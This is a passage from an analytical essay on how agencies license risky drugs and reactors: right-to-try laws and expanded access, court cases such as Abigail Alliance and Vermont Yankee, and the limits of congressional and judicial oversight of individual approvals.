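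In November 2025, the FDA withdrew its approval of Elevidys for patients who could not walk and required its most serious warning, about liver failure. The drug remains on the market for patients who can walk. Fidler (2026), in *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO*, reported that its sales were declining and that competitors were emerging. As those competitors approach the FDA, the use of microdystrophin as a surrogate is still disputed. Lee (2026), in *FDA Should Demand Proof, Not Just Protein, for Duchenne*, defended the agency's demand for proof that it predicts a clinical benefit.

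A parent whose son is losing muscle strength has reasons to accept a gene therapy that reviewers would refuse. Waiting is dangerous too, because lost muscle does not come back. But the parent is choosing for the boy, who bears the risk, so this is only partly a case of people at risk choosing for themselves. The treatment also leaves the boy with antibodies that will probably prevent him from receiving a better gene therapy of the same kind later.

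### Stricter rules and looser ones

Congress tightened accelerated approval in December 2022. The FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be underway before it approves a drug. AgencyIQ's *For the first time, FDA explains how it plans to implement* reports that, in the FDA's draft guidance, "underway" involves having detailed plans and enrolling participants. The timing matters because patients have little reason to risk a placebo once their doctor can prescribe the drug. Companies must also report on the trial's progress every six months, and the agency can withdraw an approval through a faster procedure.

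Since then the agency's attitude has shifted back and forth with its leaders. Vinay Prasad, a critic of weak surrogates, took over Marks's center in 2025 and led it during the Elevidys pause. BioPharma Dive's *Trendline on Gene Therapy* reports that gene-therapy makers' shares rallied on news of his exit, and that one such company, UniQure, reversed course and decided to file for approval after "major shifts" at the FDA. The agency has also set out a route for therapies tailored to a single patient's mutation, for which an ordinary trial is impossible. In October 2026 it announced a new plan for reviewing rare-disease drugs. Jensen (2026), in *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs*, quoted an analyst who hoped the plan would leave investors with less of a "guessing game".

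Patients have also been guessing. A family's chance of getting a drug depended heavily on whether Marks or Prasad was in charge, even though Congress did not change the standard of proof between their tenures.

### The claim to a constitutional right

Other patients wanted a right that no official could take away. Abigail Burroughs, a student, died of cancer in 2001 at 21 after failing to get experimental drugs that her doctor thought might help. Her father founded the Abigail Alliance, which asked the FDA to let companies sell drugs to terminally ill patients after Phase 1, the first safety trials. The Alliance sued after the agency refused, saying that this would give "almost total weight" to early availability.

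In *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach* (2006), two of three judges on a D.C. Circuit panel sided with the patients. The narrow right they recognized belonged to mentally competent, terminally ill adults who had no approved treatment left and were acting on a doctor's advice, and it covered only drugs that had passed Phase 1. Judge Judith Rogers argued that the government had not blocked access to new drugs for most of American history and had begun to judge effectiveness only recently. She also relied on *Cruzan*, a 1990 case in which the Supreme Court accepted that a patient may refuse life-sustaining treatment. She reasoned that people who may make a decision that will end their lives may also make one that could prolong them. The FDA could still have defended its policy, but only by showing that it was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

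In *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach* (2007), the full D.C. Circuit reversed that ruling by eight votes to two. Judge Thomas Griffith, who had dissented the year before, wrote for the majority. He traced drug regulation to a Virginia law of 1736 and argued that governments had controlled unsafe drugs as soon as they learned how to detect them. A drug that has passed Phase 1 is safe enough for a closely supervised trial, but not necessarily for sale. He noted that only about 5 percent of cancer drugs that enter trials are eventually approved. He distinguished *Cruzan* because the right to refuse treatment grew out of the old rule that forcing medicine on someone is battery, and a right not to be assaulted does not imply a right to buy a product.

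Griffith also asked how a constitutional right could begin at the end of Phase 1, since the FDA had invented Phase 1 and could redefine it. This is a good objection to the Alliance's wording but a weaker one to its principle. Rogers, in dissent, said the majority had confused whether a right exists with whether the government has good reason to limit it. SCOTUSblog described the judges as split over whether the case concerned access to experimental drugs or "a right to save one's life".

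The majority left the balance of risks and benefits to "the democratic branches", and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. But an agency had set this balance, and it had just turned the patients down. Griffith answered that the patients could still persuade Congress.

### Right to try and expanded access

Eleven years later, Congress passed the federal Right to Try Act, which President Trump signed on May 30, 2018. The Goldwater Institute, a libertarian policy group, had first promoted right-to-try laws in 41 states. The federal law lets a patient with a life-threatening disease use an unapproved drug without the FDA's permission. The patient must have run out of approved treatments, be unable to join a trial, and give written consent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Expanded Access and Right to Try*, the drug must have completed Phase 1 and still be in active development,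 and the FDA must not have put it on hold. The law limits how the agency can use patients' results against the drug, and shields those who supply it from most lawsuits.

An older route, expanded access, also provides unapproved drugs outside trials, but a doctor or company must ask the FDA first. The published figures for the two routes measure different things. The FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* counts drugs, and nobody publishes the number of patients. The FDA's *Expanded Access (Compassionate Use) Submission Data* counts requests, and each request in the table below is for one patient.

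| Period | Drugs used under right to try | Single-patient expanded access requests | Requests the FDA allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the law to 2022 | 12 | 15,676 | 15,545 |
| 2023 | 4 | 2,288 | 2,261 |
| 2024 | 5 | No figure | No figure |

(The expanded access figures are for fiscal years, which begin in October, and start with fiscal 2019. More than a third of the requests came in 2020 for emergency use of biological products, mainly blood plasma for COVID-19.)

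One drug could in principle reach hundreds of people, so the table alone does not prove that few patients used the new law. Other evidence suggests that few did. *No Evidence for Trump's Right to Try Claim* (2026) found no support for Trump's statement that the law had saved thousands of lives. It cites a survey of 238 community oncologists, of whom 46 percent had attempted to use expanded access and 14 percent right to try. Jeffrey Singer of the Cato Institute, who supported the law, now says it failed.

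The FDA allowed 99 percent of the single-patient requests, and has often answered emergency ones by telephone, so it is hard to argue that its permission is the main obstacle. Companies refuse far more often, as the former FDA official Peter Lurie says, and neither route obliges them to supply anything. They may have little of the drug to spare, can charge only their costs, and may fear that a death will harm the drug's prospects. The forum post *Why you can’t use your Right to Try* adds that so few companies take part that the approval rate is little guide to what happens to patients who never make a request. That is a fair point, but a right against the FDA does not make companies take part.

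Some politicians are extending the idea. In April 2026, Trump ordered the FDA and the Drug Enforcement Administration to create a right-to-try pathway for psychedelic drugs, including ibogaine, which can cause fatal heart rhythms. BioCentury's *Trump's psychedelic order tests review norms* (2026) raised concerns about the precedent for political intervention in drug review. Montana has begun to license clinics that offer drugs that have completed Phase 1 trials, so a state agency approves the clinic even though a federal agency has not yet approved the drug.

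### How far the argument from autonomy reaches

The philosopher Jessica Flanigan defends a much broader right in *Pharmaceutical Freedom* (2017). Doctors may not treat competent patients against their will, even to save their lives, because patients have authority over their own bodies. Flanigan argues that the same authority entitles patients to take drugs even when officials consider it unwise. In her view, the FDA could still test and certify drugs but could not ban uncertified ones.

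This view is most persuasive for an adult who is dying, has no approved treatment left, understands how little anyone knows about the drug, and pays for a drug that is not scarce. If such a person is wrong, nobody else suffers much. An official who refuses permission imposes a view about whether a few more months are worth a chance of dying sooner, a question on which the official has no special expertise. Expanded access already satisfies most of this claim. It also keeps someone in the process who has seen confidential safety data from other patients and can suggest a safer dose.

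The case for letting people at risk choose for themselves weakens when many people do so. In the 1980s and 1990s, tens of thousands of American women with breast cancer received very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant. The transplant was a procedure, so it needed no FDA license. Courts and state legislatures pressed insurers to pay for the treatment, and trials took years to recruit because few women would let chance decide whether they got it. When results arrived in 1999, most of the trials showed no gain in survival, and the treatment had killed some of the patients. Each woman's choice was understandable, but together these choices delayed evidence that all of the women needed.

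Restricting access to experimental drugs can also damage trials. Epstein describes AIDS patients who had chemists test their pills to see whether they were on placebo, or who shared pills with other participants. Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) argues that early access can improve research by collecting data from patients whom trials exclude. Such data could reveal side effects, but without a comparison group they will seldom show whether a drug works. The Right to Try Act poses little danger to trials because it covers only patients who cannot join one. Selling every drug after Phase 1, as the Alliance wanted, would be much more dangerous to them.

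Other people may also have to pay. Biogen first priced aducanumab at $56,000 a year. Medicare raised its standard monthly premium by $21.60 for 2022, and officials attributed about half of the increase to the possible cost of this one drug. Retirees who would never take it were therefore helping to pay for other people's freedom to choose it. Insurers could cover only proven drugs, but state Medicaid programs for people on low incomes generally have to cover whatever the FDA approves. Patient groups resist changing that requirement. NORD, an organization for people with rare diseases, warns in *FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* that using accelerated approval to control prices could discourage companies from developing drugs.

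In 1979, the Supreme Court refused to exempt terminally ill patients from the drug law to let them take laetrile, a worthless cancer remedy made from apricot pits. It thought Congress could reasonably protect the dying from "self-styled panaceas". Desperation does not make people incompetent, and dying patients keep the right to refuse treatment. But a seller who never has to run a trial can keep buyers from learning that the product is useless. People need information to consent, and companies produce much of it only because the FDA will not let them sell without it.

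None of this reasoning supports letting a company build a reactor without a license, because the neighbors cannot each accept or decline the risk. If people have a right to decide which risks to take with their own bodies, the neighbors have a claim to refuse, and the company's wish to build does not override it. Similarly, users of a frontier AI model can accept the risk of bad advice for themselves, but they cannot accept on a stranger's behalf the risk that someone will use the model to design a pathogen. Even some drugs endanger people who do not take them, since careless use of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria that infect others.

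The activists' other demand, to take part in the review, does apply to reactors. Congress could give people who live near a planned plant seats on the committee that reviews its safety. Federal law already reserves a seat for a consumer representative on the FDA's scientific panels.

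## Whether legislatures keep control after they delegate

People who live near a planned reactor depend on elected legislators to correct the NRC if it accepts too much risk. Congress can influence an agency in many ways, but most change how the agency decides in general, and very few let Congress change the decision on one reactor or one drug.

### Control before the agency decides

Congress has the most freedom when it writes the enabling statute. The Constitution does not set up any agencies, so Congress can create them and design their structure and operations, as the Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Authority to Influence and Control Executive Branch Agencies* (2021) explains. It can choose the safety standard, who must prove what, whom the agency must hear and how long it may take. A deadline affects every application but controls only when the agency answers.

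The Senate also confirms the agency's leaders, and senators have occasionally used this power to force a decision on one product. In 2006, Hillary Clinton and Patty Murray blocked the confirmation of Andrew von Eschenbach as FDA commissioner because the agency had spent three years putting off a decision on whether pharmacies could sell the contraceptive Plan B without a prescription. They did not demand a particular outcome, and the other 98 senators did not vote on their demand. In August the agency approved nonprescription sales to adult women, and the two senators dropped their objection.

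In *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987), Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued that the coalition that passes a law can use procedures to steer the agency without watching it. Members of Congress may not know what accident rate to accept for a new kind of reactor, but they know which groups' views should count. They can give those groups the right to receive notice, submit evidence and sue, so that the agency faces the same pressures as the legislators who wrote the law.

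The three called this stacking the deck, and it can favor the rich. McCubbins gives the example of the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which originally had to invite outside groups to write its safety rules. The commission could not afford to pay for the work, so only groups willing to pay for it themselves took part.

Slow procedures also give Congress warning. An agency that must publish its plans and hold hearings cannot surprise legislators with a finished policy that already has supporters. The NRC spent fourteen months reviewing the Clinch River construction permit, which gave members of Congress plenty of time to ask questions.

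### Police patrols and fire alarms

In 1946, Congress told its committees to exercise "continuous watchfulness" over the agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual*. Committees can hold hearings, cut budgets, and ask for audits by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. But few members have time to watch an agency continuously.

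McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished two kinds of oversight in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for trouble themselves, for instance by examining a sample of an agency's decisions. In "fire-alarm" oversight, they wait for someone to complain. McCubbins and Schwartz think legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms because these save time, show that at least one constituent cares, and let legislators take credit for solving the problem.

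Fire-alarm oversight works less well for licensing. A company knows when an agency is delaying its application, and it can pay lobbyists to complain. People put at risk by a license that the agency granted too easily may notice nothing until an accident. McCubbins observes that legislators suffer no political harm when scattered groups fail to take part, because such groups are unlikely to become an electoral force. That explains why legislators like the system, but it also means that Congress will tend to hear about wrongful refusals sooner than wrongful approvals.

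Three of the FDA's outside advisers raised the alarm about aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, by resigning in public. Two House committees investigated for eighteen months, and in December 2022 their staff criticized the agency for working unusually closely with Biogen, the drug's maker. Congress tightened the rules for accelerated approval that same month but left aducanumab's approval in place.

### Why Congress may be unable to correct an agency

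Suppose the House would tolerate a one-in-a-million chance per year of a large radioactive release from a reactor, the Senate two in a million, and the president five in a million. They settle on two in a million, but write only "adequate protection" into the law and expect the commissioners to understand that this is the level they meant.

If the commissioners allow four in a million, both houses will want to go back to two. The president prefers four and vetoes the bill, and the houses lack the votes to override. If the commissioners allow six, everyone wants a lower number, but the president still prefers six to anything below four, so Congress can get four at best. In both cases Congress cannot restore the original agreement, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

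This is a simplified version of a model that McCubbins, Noll and Weingast published in 1989 in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*. They concluded that constraining an agency beforehand is more reliable than correcting it afterwards. Their model covers a single round of bargaining, and they acknowledge that repeated dealings are more complicated. A president might, for example, accept a stricter limit in return for something else. The president can also change an agency's policy without a new law by replacing its leaders. Since *Slaughter*, the president can probably replace the NRC's commissioners too.

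### What silence from Congress means

When Congress does nothing about a license, its members may be satisfied, inattentive or deadlocked. Weingast and Moran, in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), pointed out that we would see rare hearings and perfunctory confirmations whether Congress neglected an agency or controlled it completely. Officials who expect to be punished for disobedience will obey, so Congress will seldom have to punish anyone.

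One way to test whether a legislature controls an agency is to see whether the agency changes when its overseers do. One study compared the Federal Trade Commission's cases from 1964 to 1976 with the voting records of the senators on its oversight subcommittee, as rated by a liberal advocacy group. When the subcommittee was more liberal, the commission brought more of its cases under new consumer laws such as the Truth in Lending Act and fewer under older statutes. After the 1976 election, nearly all of the subcommittee's members were new. Its average rating fell from 57 to 26 between 1977 and 1979, and Congress then punished the commission for investigations that the earlier members had encouraged.

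Weingast and Moran saw the episode as a new subcommittee reversing the old one's policy, although it looked like Congress bringing a runaway agency under control. They studied only one agency, and a change in public opinion could have moved both the senators and the commissioners. Their study is still better evidence than a count of hearings. It also suggests that an agency may obey a few committee members who do not represent Congress as a whole.

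A larger study, Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* (2018), suggests that hearings have some effect. Feinstein collected 14,431 complaints about federal agencies from inspectors general, the GAO and newspaper editorials. Problems that received a hearing were 18.5 percent less likely to come up again the next year than similar problems that did not. Some may have disappeared because editorial writers lost interest, not because the agency fixed them. Feinstein also found that committees sometimes choose not to hold a hearing because it might lead the full chamber to pass a law that the committee would dislike.

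There is also evidence of neglect. MacDonald (2023) documents a long decline in the share of hearings that one congressional committee devotes to overseeing agencies.

For a single license, one could ask whether any member of Congress knew about the disputed risk, whether anyone tried to change the decision, and who blocked the attempt. Congress's silence is not evidence of approval if no member ever heard that the hypothetical reactor lacked a second barrier.

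### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress has probably never watched an agency more closely than the Atomic Energy Commission. From 1946 to 1977, a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives handled nearly all atomic legislation for both houses. The law required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and from 1963 the committee wrote the bills that authorized all the commission's spending. In *Government of the Atom* (1963), Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal thought it might be the most powerful committee in the history of Congress.

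Most of its members wanted more nuclear power, and several came from states with atomic laboratories or plants. In 1957 they produced the Price-Anderson Act, which capped total liability for a reactor accident at $560 million, with the government covering up to $500 million. Companies could now afford to build reactors, but victims of a very large accident had no guarantee of full compensation.

The committee did respond to some safety warnings. In 1956 its chairman, Clinton Anderson, attacked the commission over the Michigan reactor. The 1957 law also introduced the public expert reports and mandatory hearings that are still part of reactor licensing. But by the early 1970s, critics of reactor safety found little sympathy on the committee. Congress abolished it in 1977 and divided its work among several other committees.

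The committee knew what the agency was doing and could change it. The problem was that its members were far keener on nuclear power than many of the people who would live beside the plants. Feinstein recommends that committees reflect the views of the whole chamber and that more than one committee oversee each agency. Having several committees would give people worried about a reactor more places to complain, but it might also make it harder for Congress to agree on a remedy.

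### The law that saved saccharin

In 1958, Congress barred the FDA from approving any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals. In March 1977, the agency announced it would ban saccharin because Canadian researchers had found bladder tumors in rats fed very large amounts of it. Saccharin was then the only artificial sweetener on the American market. People with diabetes, dieters and soft-drink companies protested, and by November Congress had passed a law that blocked the ban for eighteen months and required a warning label.

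Congress kept extending the law until scientists concluded that the rats' tumors had developed in a way that does not happen in people. Congress dropped the warning label requirement in 2000. So Congress can overrule an agency on a single product within a few months if enough voters care.

When the FDA moved to ban saccharin, it was applying a rule that Congress had written, not defying Congress. Congress then suspended the rule for this one popular product and left it in force for other additives. Millions of people had noticed that they were about to lose saccharin. If the FDA had instead approved an additive that slightly raised the risk of cancer, hardly anyone could have traced a tumor to it, and Congress would probably have received few complaints.

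### Renewing the FDA's fees

Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees to review their applications, and the fees now cover roughly two-thirds of the cost of the drug-review program. In return, the agency commits to targets such as acting on most standard applications for new drugs within ten months of accepting them for review. Congress must renew the authority to collect fees every five years, and it next expires in September 2027.

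Deadlock between the House, the Senate and the president normally helps an agency, because its policy stands. But if they can't agree to renew the FDA's user fees, the agency loses much of its money. Congress has also used the renewals to change drug regulation more broadly. After Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks, the 2007 renewal gave the FDA power to order safety studies and label changes for drugs already approved.

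The threat to let the fees lapse is not very credible, however, because the FDA would have to lay off reviewers and patients would wait longer for drugs. In 2022 the House included changes to accelerated approval in its renewal bill. Congress renewed the fees without those changes days before the deadline, then passed the changes separately in December.

Industry also has a privileged role in setting the targets. Before Congress receives the proposal, the FDA negotiates it with the companies that pay the fees and consults patient and consumer groups separately. Members can reject the proposal, but they would have to reopen the negotiations shortly before the money runs out. Renewal therefore gives Congress regular influence over how the FDA reviews drugs in general, but no vote on individual drugs.

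### Telling the NRC how to license

Congress gave the NRC much more specific instructions about licensing in the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019 (NEIMA). The act required the agency to write a licensing framework suitable for any reactor technology by the end of 2027, and to report long delays to Congress. American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026) traces the framework that the NRC published in March 2026 to this law. Executive Order 14300 also pushed the agency to hurry, so the early finish was not due to Congress alone.

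The ADVANCE Act of 2024, which passed the Senate by 88 votes to 2, cut fees for companies developing advanced reactors. It set a 25-month deadline for decisions on certain combined licenses at existing nuclear sites. It also required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society.

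Neither law changed the phrase "adequate protection" or defined it numerically. Congress told the NRC to be quicker and more flexible but left it to decide how safe a plant must be. Schoenbrod could cite this as another case of blame-shifting. A defender of delegation could answer that Congress studied reactor licensing twice in five years and chose to keep the standard. That is better evidence that Congress was satisfied with the standard than if it had passed no law, though members may have kept the phrase because they could not agree on a replacement.

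Congress may make more changes. *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill* (Finan 2026) describes six bills that the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved unanimously in September. One would let the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards skip applications that raise no new or noteworthy issues. Another would let companies start building uranium enrichment plants before they have a license, so Douglas's objection about the momentum of money already spent would apply. Others deal with mandatory hearings, the licensing of fuel reprocessing, senior staff's pay, and openness about reactors that the Department of Energy authorizes.

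These bills illustrate the 1987 theory well because they would change who examines an application, and when, without mentioning any particular plant. The first would save the safety committee time on routine designs, but it would remove a source of public warnings if the committee wrongly judged a design to be routine.

### The end of the one-house veto

For about fifty years, Congress had a more direct tool in statutory clauses that let one or both houses cancel an agency's decision without the president's signature. Weingast and Moran counted 193 statutes with such vetoes and reported that the vetoes mainly gave committees more power.

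The U.S. Supreme Court ended the legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha, a student born in Kenya, had overstayed his visa, and an immigration judge had suspended his deportation. The House then passed a resolution rejecting permanent residence for Chadha and five other people. The justices ruled for Chadha by seven votes to two. Six of them held that Congress can change someone's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president.

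Lewis Powell, the seventh, had a narrower reason that matters more for licensing. He thought the House had acted as a court by deciding whether one person met the legal requirements, without giving that person a court's protections. A utility could make the same complaint if a house of Congress vetoed its reactor license after the NRC had heard months of evidence, and so could the reactor's neighbors if it vetoed a safety condition they had won at a hearing.

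### Whether the Congressional Review Act reaches a license

Congress can still cancel agency rules under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. Both houses must pass a resolution, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. The Act's main advantage is that the resolution needs only a simple majority in the Senate, whereas most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Once Congress cancels a rule, the agency may not issue substantially the same rule unless a new law allows it.

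As written, the Congressional Review Act does not cover individual licenses. It covers only rules, and it excludes rules that apply to a particular party. Federal law classes a license as an order, and the GAO treats licensing decisions as outside the Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act* (2024). Legal Planet's *The CRA and permits* (2025) reasons that FDA drug approvals presumably fall outside it too, even though an approval affects other companies by eventually allowing generic versions.

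In 2025, Congress ignored this limit. The EPA had given California three waivers allowing it to set its own vehicle emission standards, and the new administration sent them to Congress as if they were rules. In a letter printed in the Congressional Record's *Congressional Review Act* (2025), the GAO repeated its view that such a waiver is an order, and that even if it were a rule, it would concern only one party. The Senate's parliamentarian also concluded that the Act did not apply, according to The Regulatory Review's *Getting the Most Out of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). Congress canceled the waivers anyway, and President Trump signed the resolutions in June.

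The EPA sent Congress six more waivers in the summer of 2026, including one from 2009. Federal judge Beryl Howell issued a preliminary injunction against the effort, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Bars EPA Effort to Send California Vehicle Emissions Rules to Congress* (2026). California is also challenging the 2025 resolutions in a separate case, so the courts may limit Congress's use of such resolutions.

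If they do not, Legal Planet warns, Congress could use the Act to void permits for individual facilities. After an election, for example, the NRC's new leaders could send Congress a reactor license that their predecessors had granted, and a bare majority of each house could cancel it with the president's agreement. Elected members would then be voting on a specific plant, as many critics of delegation want. But they could cancel the license after ten hours of Senate debate, without answering the safety evidence, and after the utility had spent billions. Congress also could not use this method to approve a plant, because canceling a refusal would not grant a license.

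The Act can, however, apply to a decision to abandon licensing altogether. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce a rule requiring licenses to export advanced AI chips. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the GAO concluded a year later that this announcement was itself a rule that Congress could review. Because a president can veto a resolution of disapproval, the Act is much weaker against the current administration's decisions than against the previous one's.

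### Which tools reach a single approval

Congress has other ways to affect a single project. The nuclear waste law of 1982 let a state object to a repository on its land, and the objection stood unless both houses overrode it. Nevada objected to Yucca Mountain in 2002, and Congress overrode the objection within months. Congress later stopped the project without voting to reject it, by providing no new money for the NRC's license review after 2011. The NRC's staff finished their safety evaluation with leftover funds, but the commission has never decided whether to grant the license.

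| Tool | Power over a single approval | Power over general policy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, procedures and agency structure | Shape every decision without choosing the result | Strong |
| Deadlines | Force an answer, but not a particular one | Moderate, mainly over speed |
| Confirmation | Occasionally forces an answer | Strong when a post is vacant |
| Hearings and audits | Publicity and pressure only | Moderate |
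| Budget | Can stop a review, but cannot grant a license | Strong |
| Expiring authority | Very little | Strong at each renewal |
| Congressional Review Act | None as written, though Congress used it on waivers in 2025 | Strong after a change of president |
| New statute | Can reverse almost any decision, within constitutional limits | Strong, if both houses and the president agree |

A new statute is the only clear way for Congress to reverse an individual approval, and it seldom passes one for a single product. Congress does control general policy, so it is fair to hold its members responsible for the NRC's procedures or the FDA's standard of proof, but it is much harder to treat their silence about one reactor or drug as consent.

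Congress could change this for a few exceptional cases by requiring itself to vote, as it did for Yucca Mountain. Voting on each of the dozens of new drugs the FDA approves every year would be impractical, but Congress could manage a vote on the first reactor of a new kind. That vote would also show people living nearby which of their representatives had accepted the risk.

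## Whether courts check agency approvals of risk

Courts are a limited check on an agency that accepts too much danger. A panel of three appeals judges can throw out a reactor's license in a suit brought by one neighbor, whereas Congress would have to pass a new law to reverse it. But judges consider only limited questions about a license, and many of the people whom an accident would harm cannot obtain even that review.

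### What judges ask about a license

A court reviewing the invented reactor's license could ask whether the Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC license such a plant, whether the agency held the hearings and published the studies that the law requires, and whether it explained its decision. Federal judges think Congress left it to the commission to decide whether a two-in-a-million chance of a large release is worth taking, so the court would not review that judgment.

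Judges have recently become stricter with agencies on questions of law. From 1984, under a doctrine called *Chevron*, they accepted any reasonable agency reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. In dissent, Justice Elena Kagan argued that the FDA, which regulates proteins under a special statute, could decide better than a judge when a chain of amino acids is long enough to count as a protein.

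*Loper Bright* probably changes little about how safe a reactor must be. John Roberts wrote for the majority that Congress sometimes gives an agency discretion with words like "appropriate" or "reasonable". A judge then checks only that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. "Adequate" seems to be such a word. But whether the NRC may consider cost when it defines "adequate" is a question of law, which judges would now answer without deferring to the agency.

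Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, courts check whether the agency considered the relevant facts and explained its choice. In 1983 the Supreme Court applied this test and ruled against the Reagan administration, which had repealed a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Officials had concluded that drivers would detach the belts, but had not considered requiring airbags alone. Under the same test, the commissioners could lose if they ignored the neighbors' point that the evacuation plan assumes every household has a car. They would probably win if they gave a plausible answer, even a debatable one.

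### The Fermi reactor

The sodium-cooled Enrico Fermi reactor stood on Lake Erie in Michigan, about 35 miles from the center of Detroit. Several unions opposed its construction permit because they feared for their members' health, safety and property, according to the law review note *Atomic Energy Law*. An appeals court set the permit aside, but the Supreme Court restored it in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961).

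The justices disagreed about when the Atomic Energy Commission had to be sure the plant was safe. Douglas pointed out in his dissent that the Act required a finding of adequate protection only in its section on license applications, and that it treated a construction permit as a license. He concluded that the Commission had to make the finding before construction. William Brennan, writing for the majority, allowed the Commission to put off the full finding until it issued the operating license. He noted that the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy knew of this practice and had never proposed to change it, and he took this as acquiescence by Congress. But the committee was enthusiastic about nuclear power, so its failure to object was weak evidence of wider consent.

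The commission let the reactor start in 1963. In October 1966, a loose piece of zirconium blocked the flow of coolant, and parts of two fuel assemblies melted. Nobody was hurt, and no dangerous amount of radiation escaped. The metal came from a liner that engineers had added as a safety precaution. The reactor restarted in 1970 and closed in 1972 after the commission refused to extend its license.

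The accident shows that the agency could miss an important fault when making the later safety finding, which Brennan relied on to protect the public. It does not prove that he misread the statute, and a judge who read the same documents would almost certainly have missed the fault too.

### From Calvert Cliffs to Vermont Yankee

The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970, gave opponents of nuclear power stronger legal grounds for their challenges. It requires federal agencies to study environmental harm before making major decisions. The Atomic Energy Commission collected these studies but told its hearing boards to ignore them unless somebody raised an environmental objection.

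Opponents of a plant at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay, challenged this practice. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), Judge J. Skelly Wright of the D.C. Circuit wrote that the practice made "a mockery of the Act". His court ordered the commission to weigh environmental costs for every plant, whether or not anyone objected. The commission did not appeal, and licensing nearly stopped for about eighteen months while it rewrote its procedures. The ruling delayed many plants, but the judges were enforcing a law that Congress had just passed.

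The next dispute concerned nuclear waste. *The Story of Vermont Yankee* (Metzger 2005) begins in 1966, when a company applied to build a reactor in Vernon, Vermont. The Natural Resources Defense Council wanted the licensing hearing to cover the waste. The commission instead covered it in a general rule, which gave the environmental effects of nuclear fuel such low values that they would hardly affect any licensing decision. On permanent storage, the commission relied mainly on a short statement by one of its own officials, whom opponents could not cross-examine.

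In 1976 the D.C. Circuit found this inadequate. Its chief judge, David Bazelon, doubted that judges could master nuclear science. He thought they should instead make agencies use procedures that would expose weak evidence.

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that approach in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978). William Rehnquist wrote that judges may not normally add procedures to those that Congress or the agency has chosen. He added that nuclear power might or might not prove cheap and safe, but "Congress has made a choice to at least try nuclear energy", and judges may not reopen that choice while claiming to review an agency.

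Congress had decided to try nuclear power, as Rehnquist said, but it had left the commission to decide how safe a plant must be. Two years later, in the *Benzene* case, he objected to that kind of delegation.

### Predictions that nobody can test yet

The waste rule returned to the Supreme Court in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The NRC had told its licensing boards to assume that a sealed underground repository would release no radiation, although no such repository existed. It admitted that this assumption was uncertain and argued that overestimates elsewhere in the rule would compensate. The Court upheld the rule without dissent. Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that judges must generally defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

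This makes judicial review weakest for new technologies, which the agency also understands least. The best defense of the ruling is that a judge's guess would be worse than the agency's. Still, judges can require an agency to consider what happens if its prediction is wrong. In *New York v. NRC* (2012), the D.C. Circuit faulted the commission for assuming that a repository for spent fuel would be ready when needed, and told it to consider that one might never be built. The NRC issued no final licenses that depended on the assumption for two years while it wrote a longer study. The study gave the public a better explanation of the NRC's policy but left the policy unchanged, concluding that spent fuel could stay safely at the plants. The NRC won when opponents sued again.

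Judges are less likely to demand such a study since *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). The case concerned a planned 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of northeastern Utah. The environmental review ran to about 3,600 pages, but the D.C. Circuit wanted more analysis of the extra drilling and refining that the line would encourage. All eight participating justices ruled for the railway. Brett Kavanaugh wrote that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects, and that judges should defer to its choice of how much detail to include. A court does not always have to cancel an approval, even if the study was flawed. The ruling does not affect the NRC's duty to find a plant safe, but it makes the kind of lawsuit that stopped licensing in 1971 harder to win.

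### Objectors without a personal injury

A challenger needs standing to bring any of these questions before a federal judge. Standing requires a concrete injury, actual or likely, that results from the challenged act and that a court could remedy.

The FDA approved mifepristone, a drug for ending pregnancies, in 2000 and relaxed its restrictions on the drug in 2016 and 2021. Doctors and medical associations that oppose abortion sued, and in April 2023 Matthew Kacsmaryk, a federal judge in Texas, ruled for them. Papagiannopoulos, in *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, calls the decision unprecedented. It would have taken the drug off the market nationwide after more than twenty years, but the Supreme Court put the decision on hold.

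In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the justices unanimously held that the doctors had no standing. The doctors did not prescribe or take mifepristone, so they had to show that other people's use of it would hurt them. They said they might have to treat complications against their consciences, and would lose time and money. The Court said that federal law already let them refuse to take part in abortions, and that their other losses were too speculative. It added that even if nobody else could sue, some issues may be left to politics.

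It is reasonable to expect people who object to a drug on principle to vote and lobby like anyone else. That recourse is less satisfying for people who fear physical harm from a product they don't use, because Congress seldom reverses a single approval.

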